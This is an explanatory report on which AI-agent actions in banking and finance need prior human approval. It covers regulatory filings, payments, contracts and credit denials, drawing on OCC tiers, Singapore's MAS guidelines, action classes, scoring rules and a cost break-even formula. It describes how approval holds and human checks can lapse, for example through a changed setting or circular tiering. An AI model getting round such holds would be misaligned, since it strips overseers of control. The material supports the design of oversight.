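# Which AI decisions in finance need human approval first: regulatory filings, financial postings and contractual commitments

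## What prior approval means and which acts are at issue

Banks, brokers and insurers have long used software to score customers, match payments and fill in reports. Some now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that can produce text and also act through software tools, for instance by submitting a form or releasing a payment. A firm can let an agent act alone or require a person's approval first. Approval takes staff time and delays customers, so firms require it only for some actions and need a basis for choosing which ones.

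A bank might have two AI agents in its anti-money-laundering team. The first reads alerts from the bank's monitoring software, pulls up the customer's transactions and drafts a suspicious activity report, the form on which a US bank notifies the Treasury that it suspects a crime. The second has permission to send the report. If the draft mixes up two customers with the same surname, an analyst can fix the mistake in a few minutes before the report is sent. Once the second agent sends it, a government database links the wrong person to a suspected crime. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that the report exists, so the customer cannot point out the error. The bank can file a correction if it notices the mistake, but investigators may have read the original by then.

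The report's wording is the same in the folder and in the database, but sending it adds a recipient who may act on it, and the bank can no longer change its mind without consequences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly says in its November framework for examiners that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

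### Approval before an act and review after it

Definitions of an AI agent vary. Ruppert of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as systems that complete tasks autonomously, without human intervention. Read strictly, this would exclude an agent that has to wait for a person before each payment, though Ruppert adds that agents operate with varying degrees of autonomy and oversight. *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey from the research centre FinRegLab (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), notes that "agent" sometimes refers to advice chatbots that cannot take any action for the user. These chatbots can give bad advice, but they take no actions that a person could approve beforehand.

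Prior approval means that a named person authorises a specific act before it takes effect. In the bank's case, an analyst would open the draft, compare it with the transactions and release it under her own name. A second agent's sign-off does not qualify, because no person gives it. Nor does a standing instruction to "send all reports above a risk score of 80", because nobody has looked at the particular report.

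A firm's decision to put an agent into service also differs from prior approval, though both are called approval. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes firms that authorise an agent once, based on accuracy figures from the day the vendor's product arrived, while the vendor keeps updating the underlying model. Han proposes renewing the authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. That would make approval of the system more meaningful, but it would not ensure that anyone looks at an individual loan or report before it goes out.

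After-the-fact review is a check that a person makes once the act has taken effect, on every case or on a sample. It doesn't delay the act, and a reviewer who sees a hundred cases together may spot a pattern that an approver seeing them one at a time would miss. Its value depends on what the firm can still repair. If an agent books a taxi fare under the wrong expense heading, a monthly review is enough. For the report on the wrong customer, a monthly review comes too late to do much more than establish how long the error has been in the database.

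These ideas draw on two older controls. One is maker-checker, which bars whoever prepares a transaction from also releasing it, so one clerk enters a payment and another sends it. The rule was meant to add a second, independent judgement, which two user accounts do not guarantee. The bank's pair of agents only weakly resembles maker-checker. One drafts and the other sends, but the second may simply transmit whatever it receives. Even if it checks the draft, it may run on the same underlying model as the first and miss the same confusion of surnames.

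Delegated authority is permission for a person or system to act for a firm within written limits. A branch manager, for example, might be allowed to lend up to a fixed sum and have to refer anything larger. Firms can write similar limits for AI agents. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), suggests putting these limits in the contract with the agent's supplier. In its example, a customer service agent may answer account enquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. Mayer Brown also advises stating the exact threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person. No regulator requires either measure.

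Prior approval and delegated authority guard against different failures. Ruppert lists an agent acting without human validation and approval as a separate risk from an agent exceeding the user's actual or intended authority. An agent with a $10,000 lending limit can stay within it and still make poor loans that no one has reviewed. An approver can also review a loan carefully and authorise it when neither she nor the agent had the authority to make it.

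### The acts at issue

Four kinds of act raise the question of approval most often in finance.

A regulatory filing is a report, return or attestation, such as a suspicious activity report, that a firm submits to a public authority. A posting is an entry in the firm's ledger or in a customer's account, such as the credit an agent enters to return a disputed card payment to the cardholder. A contractual commitment binds the firm to an outside party; an agent makes one when it accepts a supplier's offer to renew a software licence. Decisions about customers determine what the firm will provide to a person or business, for example when an agent turns down a loan application.

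These kinds overlap. When a lender's agent issues loan terms and the borrower accepts, the agent has made a decision about a customer and committed the firm, and a person or system must post the payment when the money goes out. The kinds also do not match the categories firms use to buy and describe agents. Ruppert's list of types in use or under exploration includes trade execution agents, surveillance agents for trading and money laundering, and "process automation" agents that work across several systems. A process automation agent might perform all four kinds of act in one afternoon. A firm that sets its approval rules by agent rather than by act will therefore tend either to delay a good deal of harmless work or to let some serious acts proceed without approval.

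The acts at issue include omissions. If an AI agent closes a money-laundering alert and the suspicion was sound, the bank fails to send the authorities a report it was required to send. This mistake is also harder to find later than a bad filing, because no outside recipient will complain about it.

### Four degrees of authority

Han sorts financial agents into four levels by how much authority the firm has given them: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. The table below follows Han's and covers five areas of business.

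| Area | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Surface information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance alone |
| Compliance and anti-money-laundering | Retrieve evidence | Recommend how to dispose of an alert | Close or escalate the alert | Monitor and act |
| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
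| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |

In the credit row, suppose a bakery applies for a loan of $50,000. An agent that only assists fetches and summarises the bakery's credit file, and a loan officer reads the summary, decides and sets the terms. An agent with authority to recommend also proposes terms, such as five years at 9 per cent, but the officer still has to write and send the offer. An agent that acts with approval prepares the offer and sends it once the officer agrees; until then, the software holds it. An autonomous agent approves, denies or prices the loan itself, and the officer sees the case later only if it is included in a sample.

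The underlying model can be the same throughout, as Han points out. What grows is the burden of evidence. If the agent only summarises the file, the lending decision and the reasons for it belong to the officer. If the agent denies the loan, the bank must be able to show afterwards how the agent arrived at the denial. Han writes the shortfall, which he names the Verifiability Gap, as

G = max{0, ρ(A) − V},

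where A is the authority that the firm has delegated, ρ(A) the amount of verification which that authority calls for, and V the amount that the firm can still supply from what it kept. Moving an agent one column to the right in the table raises ρ(A). Unless the firm also keeps better records, V stays where it was and the gap opens. The accuracy of the decision does not enter the formula, so a correct denial can still be one that the bank is unable to substantiate.

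In Han's experiment on credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the earlier denial. One applicant close to a cut-off proves that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. Prior approval would not have restored the old model, but it could have left a record of who accepted the denial and why, provided that the bank kept what the officer saw at the time.

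Recommending and acting with approval may feel almost identical to the officer, since in both cases she reads a proposal and agrees or disagrees. But an agent that recommends has no connection to the system that issues offers, so nothing goes out if she is away. An agent that acts with approval has that connection, and only a software hold prevents it from issuing the offer without her. If the hold fails, or someone changes a setting to clear a backlog, the agent becomes autonomous without anyone having decided that it should.

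A lender using the table would also have to decide for itself whether a person must approve denials. Under "act with approval", the credit agent issues approved terms, but denials appear only under "act autonomously". A lender that copied this literally would have a person review every offer but none of the refusals, although refused applicants are more likely to ask for an explanation. Han aims to show how the need for evidence rises with authority, and he does not say which acts belong in which column.

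### Where a requirement for approval comes from

No single statute lists the acts for which a financial firm must get a person's approval before an AI agent proceeds. A firm has to compile the list from three sources, some much more binding than others.

Some laws require a person's signature or judgement on a particular act. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. The rule does not mention AI agents, but it still applies when a firm uses one. An agent can prepare the report, but the firm cannot let it certify the report in the officers' place, however capable it is.

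Supervisory guidance is weaker because it describes practices that a supervisor regards as sound, usually without making them compulsory. Examples include the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the November bulletin that introduced the examiners' framework, and Singapore's guidelines on AI risk. Guidance can still shape what firms do, because examiners ask about the subjects it covers. They also ask about other subjects. In October, two unnamed people told Reuters that US regulators were questioning banks about how they approve agents' actions, what limits they place on the systems and whether people remain involved in key decisions (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The agencies declined to comment. If the account is right, a bank needs answers to these questions even where no document requires it to have an approval step.

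Everything else is the firm's own policy. Quick and colleagues found that many financial firms first brought in generative AI as a "copilot", which gives employees suggestions or rough drafts and leaves the final action and sign-off to them. The firms did so partly because the models gave inconsistent answers and invented facts. Suppliers also set rules. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the product prompted the user for approval before a purchase, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. A bank that builds on a supplier's model inherits such choices, which the supplier may revise. In OpenAI's design, the approval also came from the customer using the product, which does not help a bank that wants one of its own employees to authorise the act.

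A register of controls is more useful if it records the source of each approval rule, because the source determines who can relax it. A head of operations who finds that approvals are slowing down refunds can change the firm's own policy by the end of the week, but she cannot waive a signature that a statute requires. If the register lists both simply as "human approval needed", someone may eventually try to waive the statutory one.

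### The US guidance on models and its exclusion of agents

A US bank looking for federal guidance on controlling an AI agent will probably start with the guidance on models, which does not cover agents. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers cite as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices for tools that the guidance does not cover.

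The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the text as leaving the excluded tools under the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general, and the wording supports that reading. But banks lose detailed guidance. SR 26-2 replaced both the general model guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, so from April the bank with the two reporting agents had no interagency model guidance that addressed those agents.

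The guidance can also cover only part of a single workflow. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. If the bakery's lender uses an agent that calls a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance appears to cover the scoring model but not the agent that acts on the score. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which includes much of what the OCC meant by a simple agent that can start transactions.

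Even where it applies, SR 26-2 would not require human approval. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. But they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The absence of guidance calling for human checks would therefore do little to protect a bank whose agent sends out false reports.

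The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the three agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. Nearly three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It does not appear to have come out by the start of December 2026, though only a check of the Federal Register, where the government publishes such notices, can confirm that. Late in the year, the FDIC published a request separate from the joint one. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request mentions agentic AI among the emerging technologies but asks for comment on how the FDIC examines banks' information technology. The OCC's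 November framework covers agents, but it addresses the OCC's own examiners and, as Mayer Brown notes, creates no new supervisory expectations.

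## How impact is rated: regulatory, financial and customer effects

To choose which actions need approval, a firm has to rank them by seriousness. A practical way to start is to ask what would happen if the agent got each one wrong and nobody caught the mistake before it took effect. A wrong suspicious activity report misleads an authority, a wrong wire transfer loses money, and a wrong refusal leaves a customer without a loan.

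### What can go wrong

Regulatory impact covers rule breaches, penalties and false statements to an authority, which don't always occur together. A bank that files an accurate quarterly return a day late has missed a deadline but misled nobody. Overstating its capital in a return filed on time is more serious, because its supervisor may not ask the questions that the true figure would have prompted. A false return is also much harder to notice than a late one.

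Financial impact covers losses, misstatements and lost liquidity. A firm makes a loss when its agent pays a fraudster's invoice. A misstatement can occur without any payment. If the agent records a $2 million cost in the wrong year, the profit reported to investors is wrong by $2 million. Liquidity is the cash a firm can use right away. If an agent sends $50 million to the right counterparty two days early, the firm loses none of it but may have to borrow that afternoon to meet its other payments.

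An agent can deny customers a service, delay it or treat them unfairly. For example, it might refuse a loan, freeze an account on the day rent is due, or ask only applicants from one district for extra documents. An approver who reads one of these document requests will probably find nothing wrong with it, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many requests. Prior approval therefore protects customers better against outright mistakes than against bias.

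One act can cause regulatory, financial and customer harm. If a lender's AI agent misreads a bakery's credit file and refuses the loan, the bakery goes without the money and the lender loses the interest. The notice of reasons that US lenders must send after a refusal will also contain a false reason. Rating the three effects separately still helps the firm choose an approver. A treasurer can judge how a payment affects the firm's cash but is the wrong person to judge whether a refusal was fair.

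### Circumstances that raise or lower the rating

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost the firm can undo the act. It changes the rating more than any other circumstance, because a mistake that the firm can undo in a minute does little harm, however large it first looks. Even when a bank can lift a mistaken card block in seconds, though, the customer may already have abandoned their shopping at the till.

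Permissions are what the agent's credentials allow it to do, which may be more than its job requires. An agent that only drafts reports but holds credentials for the filing system can file a report by mistake, so the firm should rate it by what it can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, also distinguishes between tools the firm fixed in advance and tools the agent assembles as it works. When the agent assembles its own tools, nobody can list all its permissions beforehand.

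Scale is the number of people or transactions that one mistake can affect. A clerk who misreads a fee rule may overcharge a dozen customers before a colleague notices, while an agent that makes the same mistake could overcharge thousands overnight. Hsu and colleagues point out that one fault can also affect many agents when staff build them on a shared platform, as the bank BNY reports 20,000 of its employees do. If the platform issues credentials that are too broad, every agent has the fault, and reviewing a single agent would not show how far it extends.

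Data sensitivity matters even when an agent takes no action, because an agent that reads customers' files could expose them. Prior approval does little to prevent this, since an analyst who approves a report before it goes out cannot prevent a leak that happened earlier, while the agent was gathering evidence. Sensitive data is a reason to restrict what the agent can read. If a firm also uses it to raise the approval rating, people will have to approve actions when the risk comes from the agent's access to the data.

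The remaining circumstance is autonomy, or how much the agent does without a person. A firm has to treat it carefully, because deciding whether to require approval also decides how much autonomy the agent has. The OCC's tiers show how this can go wrong.

### The OCC's four tiers

The OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It uses the term "super intelligence", which, as Legal 500 explains in *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), federal agencies now apply to artificial intelligence under an executive order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists the factors that examiners may consider:

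- the consequence of a decision or action, and whether the bank can reverse it
- the possible impact on customers, finances, compliance or operations
- the system's autonomy and the scope of its permissions
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether the bank can explain or trace the outputs
- where the system comes from, including whether the bank built it or relies on a supplier

This section does not rate operational impact, such as an outage, separately because it affects the need for approval mainly through missed payments, late filings and waiting customers. Explainability matters most for decisions about people. According to Legal 500, the OCC asks whether a bank can trace an AI output to a rationale that is adequate for legal duties, such as the notice required after a refusal of credit.

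From these factors the OCC derives four illustrative tiers. The table condenses the version in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with partial or full autonomy; little or no way back; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
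| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, disposal of money-laundering alerts, code that changes internal systems or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must review; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries for credit memos, research |
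| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; a person controls everything | Office productivity tools, general coding help, staff questions |

A coding assistant is in Tier 4 when it suggests a formula to an employee and in Tier 2 when it helps change who can see customer data, though the same product may do both. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, whatever its label.

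The OCC's comparison between a simple agent that can start transactions and a sophisticated model that only drafts rests on the same reasoning. Suppose a bank uses a short script to pay any invoice whose number matches a purchase order. If a supplier's software starts sending each invoice twice and the script does not check for duplicates, the bank pays twice until someone looks at the account. A large language model that writes internal memos is far more complex and may make more mistakes, but an employee reads each memo and can correct it before anyone relies on it. The script fits the profile of Tier 1, and the memo writer fits that of Tier 3 or 4.

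None of the examples is a regulatory filing, a ledger posting or a supplier contract. The profile of Tier 1 refers to financial or customer impact but not to regulatory impact, although compliance is among the OCC's factors. A bank could argue that an agent that files suspicious activity reports belongs in Tier 2, by analogy with the disposal of alerts. Tier 1 seems the better fit, because a bank can reopen an alert that an agent closed by mistake but cannot undo the disclosure once an investigator has read a report.

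The OCC gives no formula for turning the factors into a tier and, as Greenberg Traurig notes, attaches no fixed controls to any tier. Examiners are to use judgement about the bank's size, complexity and risks. Two banks could therefore, with good reason, put the same agent in different tiers.

The tiers also do not bind banks, since the framework creates no new requirements and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI with them. A bank may choose to use the tiers in its approval policy, but departing from them does not justify a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding by which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. Crowell & Moring explain that under standards in force since 2 November, such a finding requires an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. A bank that rates its payment agent too low may still receive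 a finding, but only because of what the agent did or the risk it created.

A bank that borrows the tiers will run into a circularity, because they describe an agent partly by the human checks around it. "Human-in-the-loop" is the OCC's term for prior approval. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person watches the system and has the authority and a practical chance to intervene. Suppose a bank places its payment agent in Tier 1 and assigns a clerk to approve each payment. A manager could then argue that the agent belongs in a lower tier because it has a person in the loop. A year later, another manager sees the lower tier and removes the clerk, because a moderate risk hardly seems to need one. The agent then makes payments without prior approval, as it did when the bank placed it in Tier 1.

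*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (National Law Review) reports that the OCC wants human involvement to depend on an action's consequences, its reversibility and the system's autonomy. To avoid circular reasoning, a bank can first rate the impact as if the action would go ahead without human approval, then use that rating alone to decide whether the action needs approval.

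### Singapore: impact, complexity and reliance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, included this separation in its proposed guidelines on AI risk. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the proposal called for firms to assess both inherent and residual risk materiality. Materiality means how much a use of AI could matter to the firm or its customers. Inherent materiality is the level before the firm applies any controls, and residual materiality is the level afterwards. For the payment agent, the bank would use the inherent rating to decide whether to require the clerk, and the residual rating to judge how much risk remains with the clerk in place. A low residual rating would then be evidence that the clerk is useful rather than a reason to remove her.

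MAS published the proposal in November 2025. The release, carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione, named three dimensions for the assessment: impact, complexity and reliance. According to a summary by the consultancy Waystone, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), impact covers effects on customers, operations and compliance; complexity covers opaque models and data problems; and reliance covers how far mission-critical decisions and customer outcomes depend on the AI.

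Only the first of these is about harm. Complexity and reliance concern the system and how staff use it, which affect how likely a mistake is and how likely someone is to notice it. Reliance can grow without any change to the software. An analyst who rewrites most of what an agent drafts relies on it very little. If after six months she finds the drafts usually good and starts forwarding them unread, the bank's reliance has increased, and the rating should rise too.

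Complexity is a less useful measure in the OCC's example. The script that pays invoices scores low on complexity because it has no opaque model and little data to go wrong. If a firm averaged the three dimensions, that score would lower the rating of an agent that can empty an account. Complexity still matters because when an opaque model makes a bad decision, the firm may need weeks to find out why and which other decisions share the fault. It is therefore a good reason for more testing and closer monitoring, but an agent's simplicity doesn't justify letting it act unsupervised.

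MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives the start dates:

- 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems
- 7 October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of AI and for the firm's capabilities

The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including the agents that the US model guidance leaves out. Neither phase has begun as of December 2026. The proposal grouped the materiality assessment with the inventory of AI uses, and human oversight with the life cycle controls. If the final guidelines keep that grouping, a bank in Singapore will need its ratings a year before it needs the human checks that those ratings require. It would be unwise for the bank to wait the full year to add those checks to an agent it had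 already rated as dangerous. The three dimensions also come from the proposal, so a firm should take their definitions from the final guidelines before building a scale on them.

### Twelve classes of action

The OCC and MAS rate uses of AI, such as underwriting or fraud detection. Hsu and colleagues classify the actions an AI agent takes, which is closer to what an approval policy needs. Their classes are part of a longer description of the agent that also covers its autonomy, operating setting and controls.

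| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest what to do with an alert | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partial |
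| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, settle | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious activity report, return, attestation | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
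| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Increases what agents can do |

Hsu and colleagues observe that, on this classification alone, an agent that reads data with full autonomy is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The action at the end of the chain therefore matters more than the degree of autonomy. The same holds when a firm splits a task between agents. In the anti-money-laundering team described earlier, the agent that drafts performs A3 and the agent that sends performs A10. A bank that rated only the drafting agent would miss the A10 action. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording the group's combined action, here A10, and the points along the chain where the firm can stop it.

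"Irreversible" needs some interpretation for filings. Correcting a routine return may repair almost all of the damage, but the bank must still answer for the official statement it made. The class of filings ranges from a suspicious activity report on the wrong customer to a late correction of a branch address, so a firm will want to divide it further.

Hsu and colleagues order the classes by consequence as well as reversibility, so the class numbers do not form a scale. For example, a blocked card, which the bank can partly reverse, comes after an external message, which is hard to reverse. Averaging the class numbers would therefore produce a meaningless figure.

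The classification has no class for contracts. If an agent accepts a supplier's offer by email, the act would fall under A7, external communication, which also covers telling customers about new opening hours. But an acceptance binds the firm, and the classification assigns a legal effect only to filings. An order that the firm may cancel within a set time resembles A8, while a three-year contract with no right to cancel is closer to A10. A firm that adopts the classes would benefit from adding one for commitments.

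Ledger postings have no class either. An entry that an agent prepares but does not post is A5. Once posted, it is closer to A6, because an accountant can cancel it with an opposite entry, though both remain in the ledger. Cancelling works less well after the firm has published accounts that include the mistake. A credit to a customer's account is also a ledger posting, but the customer can withdraw the money the same day, so a bank should treat it as A9, a movement of funds.

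A refusal of credit ranges from A4, when the agent recommends it, to A7, when the agent tells the applicant. These classes don't reflect how much the refusal matters to the applicant, so a lender using them alone would rate a refusal no higher than a newsletter. Hsu and colleagues record the effect on the applicant in a separate modifier for customer and market impact, alongside the agent's level of autonomy.

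Hsu and colleagues circulated the draft for comment in September, so the classes may change. An agent's class shows how hard its acts are to undo, but the draft leaves the choice of controls to firms and their regulators.

### Averages, highest scores and floors

After a firm rates an action on several dimensions, it needs a rule for turning those ratings into one decision about approval. The choice of rule can matter more than any single rating. The firm could average the ratings or take the highest. It could also set floors, which are minimum ratings that apply to specific kinds of action regardless of their scores.

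Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a general scheme from the Responsible AI Institute, use both an average and a highest score. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, among them autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, memory and data sensitivity. They then place it in one of three tiers, where Tier 3 is the most dangerous, the reverse of the OCC's order. Their rules are as follows:

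- Low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- High, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent works with full autonomy.

ARC rates an agent by its highest score on any dimension. A single 3 makes the agent high, a single 2 with no 3s makes it medium, and all 1s make it low. ARC also reports the average score, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate low from medium, but the average never changes the rating.

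The average should not determine the rating because it can hide a high score on one dimension. In a scheme with twelve dimensions, an agent that scores 3 on one and 1 on all the others averages 14/12, or 1.17. It would need to score 3 on three dimensions to reach 1.5. A scheme that used only the average, with 1.5 as the threshold, would therefore give a low rating to an agent whose actions were irreversible but otherwise harmless. Each added dimension further reduces the effect of any single score on the average.

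ARC's illustrative scores oddly put agents that carry out purchases, payments and claims in the medium tier, with an average of 1.25 and no score above 2. An assistant that only answers questions to support a decision is rated high because it may read regulated data. Liu and colleagues give the transaction agents a 1 for authority to act, which ARC's rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3. That correction would move the agents to the high tier, although their average would rise only to 1.42, still below 1.5. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as typical cases and acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but a bank that copied this row would start its payment agents one tier too low.

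Taking the highest score across dimensions rates too many things high. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four come out high and none low. Adding dimensions makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each dimension has an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 3. A scheme with three dimensions would then rate 27 per cent of agents high, and a scheme with twelve would rate 72 per cent. If most acts need approval, the approvers have less time for each.

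Liu and colleagues defend the highest-score rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This is persuasive when each dimension is a harm, since an act that would badly hurt a customer should rate high even if it costs the firm nothing. But most of ARC's dimensions are features of an agent. One of them gives a 3 for long-term memory, so an agent that codes taxi fares would land in the top tier if it remembered last year's fares. The items closest to harm in finance, such as payment processing and credit decisions, are in a separate checklist that affects the recommended controls but not the tier. A highest-score rule works best with a few dimensions, each of which would justify requiring approval by itself.

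The table applies the rules to six acts. The ratings are illustrative, run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and assume that nobody approves the act. The accrual is a $4,000 entry for electricity the firm has used but not yet paid for. The wire sends $60,000 to a supplier that the firm knows and has checked against sanctions lists. The contract is for office software at $40,000 a year, which the firm can leave early by paying a charge. The loan is the bakery's. An average below 1.5 counts as low, and one of 2.5 or more counts as high. The firm always rates regulatory filings, payments it cannot recall and contracts longer than a year as high. For everything else, it uses the average.

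| Act | Regulatory | Financial | Customer | Hard to undo | Average | Highest score | Average with floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a suspicious activity report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00, low | Low | Low |
| File the report | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.25, medium | High | High |
| Post a routine accrual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00, low | Low | Low |
| Release a supplier wire | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75, medium | High | High |
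| Sign a three-year contract | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50, medium | Medium | High |
| Decline a loan | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00, medium | High | Medium |

The draft and the accrual are rated low under every rule. The ratings of the other four acts depend on the rule, and the average puts all four in the middle. A manager can't use the average to choose between them, and no act is rated high, not even a false report to an authority that the bank cannot take back. The contract is also only just in the middle. If a second rater considered $40,000 a year a small sum and scored it 1, the average would fall to 1.25 and the contract would need no more attention than the accrual. Its highest score would still be 2 because of the charge for leaving.

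The floors raise the contract's rating above its highest score. Whether this is sensible depends on the firm, and it may be excessive for a small software licence. A floor based only on length ignores the price, so firms usually combine such rules with money thresholds.

The declined loan shows the weakness of floors, which apply only to what someone thought to list. This firm's list covers authorities, payments and contracts but not customers, so the refusal keeps its average of 2.00, which hides the 3 for customer impact. The highest-score rule flags the refusal without a list.

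The table deliberately omits data sensitivity. The draft report would score 3 on it because it contains confidential details of a suspected crime. Under the highest-score rule, the draft would then rate high, and an analyst would have to approve creating a document she will read anyway.

Reversibility causes a similar problem if a firm treats it as one more score. A bank cannot unsend a message about opening hours, so the message scores 3 for being hard to undo and comes out high, although it can hardly hurt anyone. The firm can avoid this by letting reversibility adjust the rating. Let m be the highest of the three impact scores:

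m = max(regulatory, financial, customer).

The rating is m, the act's highest impact score. If the act is very hard to undo, the rating goes up one level, to a maximum of 3. This raises the wire from 2 to 3 and the message from 1 to only 2. All six acts in the table keep the same result as under the highest-score rule.

This adjusted rule, with a few minimum ratings added, seems the best way to decide which acts need approval. The rating reflects a serious harm to one group even when the act is harmless to everyone else, and the rule does not require approval for every email. It still rates one act at a time, so the firm has to consider scale separately. One wrong accrual of $4,000 is trivial, but an agent that repeats the error in 500 entries misstates the accounts by $2 million.

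The firm can then use the floors for a narrower purpose. If a law requires a particular officer to sign a report, the firm can make that signature a floor, so that it is required however low the rating is.

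## Where to set the threshold for approval

A bank that sends thousands of supplier payments a day cannot have a person review every one, even if it rates them all as hard to undo. It can instead require approval only above a set amount. A firm can choose that amount by comparing the loss an approver prevents with the cost of the approver's time. This is better than picking a round figure such as $5,000, which is easy to remember but may be far too high or too low.

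### The break-even rule

Approving a payment is worth the cost when

p × L × u × q > c,

where p is the chance that the proposed payment is wrong, L the amount at stake, u the share of it that the firm could not recover later, q the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops) and c the cost of review and delay.

Without approval, the firm expects to lose p × L × u on each payment. An approver who stops a share q of the wrong payments saves that share of the loss. The break-even payment is therefore c / (p × u × q), and approval saves more than it costs on any larger payment.

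Suppose an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong (0.5%), the firm never recovers 60% of the money it sends in error, and the approver stops 70% of the wrong payments. Each review costs $6, perhaps $4 for four minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour and $2 for the delay. Review breaks even at a payment of 6 / (0.005 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about $2,857. Among 10,000 payments of $5,000, 50 would be wrong, and without review the firm would lose $150,000. Reviewing them all would cost $60,000 and prevent $105,000 of that loss. If the payments were $2,000 each, review would still cost $60,000 but prevent only $42,000 in losses.

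These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to all of them. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the rest.

| Case | Break-even payment |
|---|---|
| As above | $2,857 |
| Approver stops 20% of wrong payments | $10,000 |
| New supplier, 5% of payments wrong | $286 |
| Firm recovers 90% of money sent in error | $17,143 |
| Review costs $20 | $9,524 |

The rule assumes that the approver can only stop a payment. If she sometimes stops correct payments, c should include the resulting late fees and harm to supplier relations. A reviewer who redoes the work has to meet a higher standard than one who only checks it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a senior one. Ignoring the cost of the junior's remaining steps, handing over is worthwhile only if the junior's chance of being right is below s − c/L, where s is the senior's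 chance of being right. By that test, if an agent is right 99.5 per cent of the time, there is no benefit in having its work redone by an analyst who is right 98 per cent of the time, though the same analyst could still be useful for checking it.

### When the approver is weak

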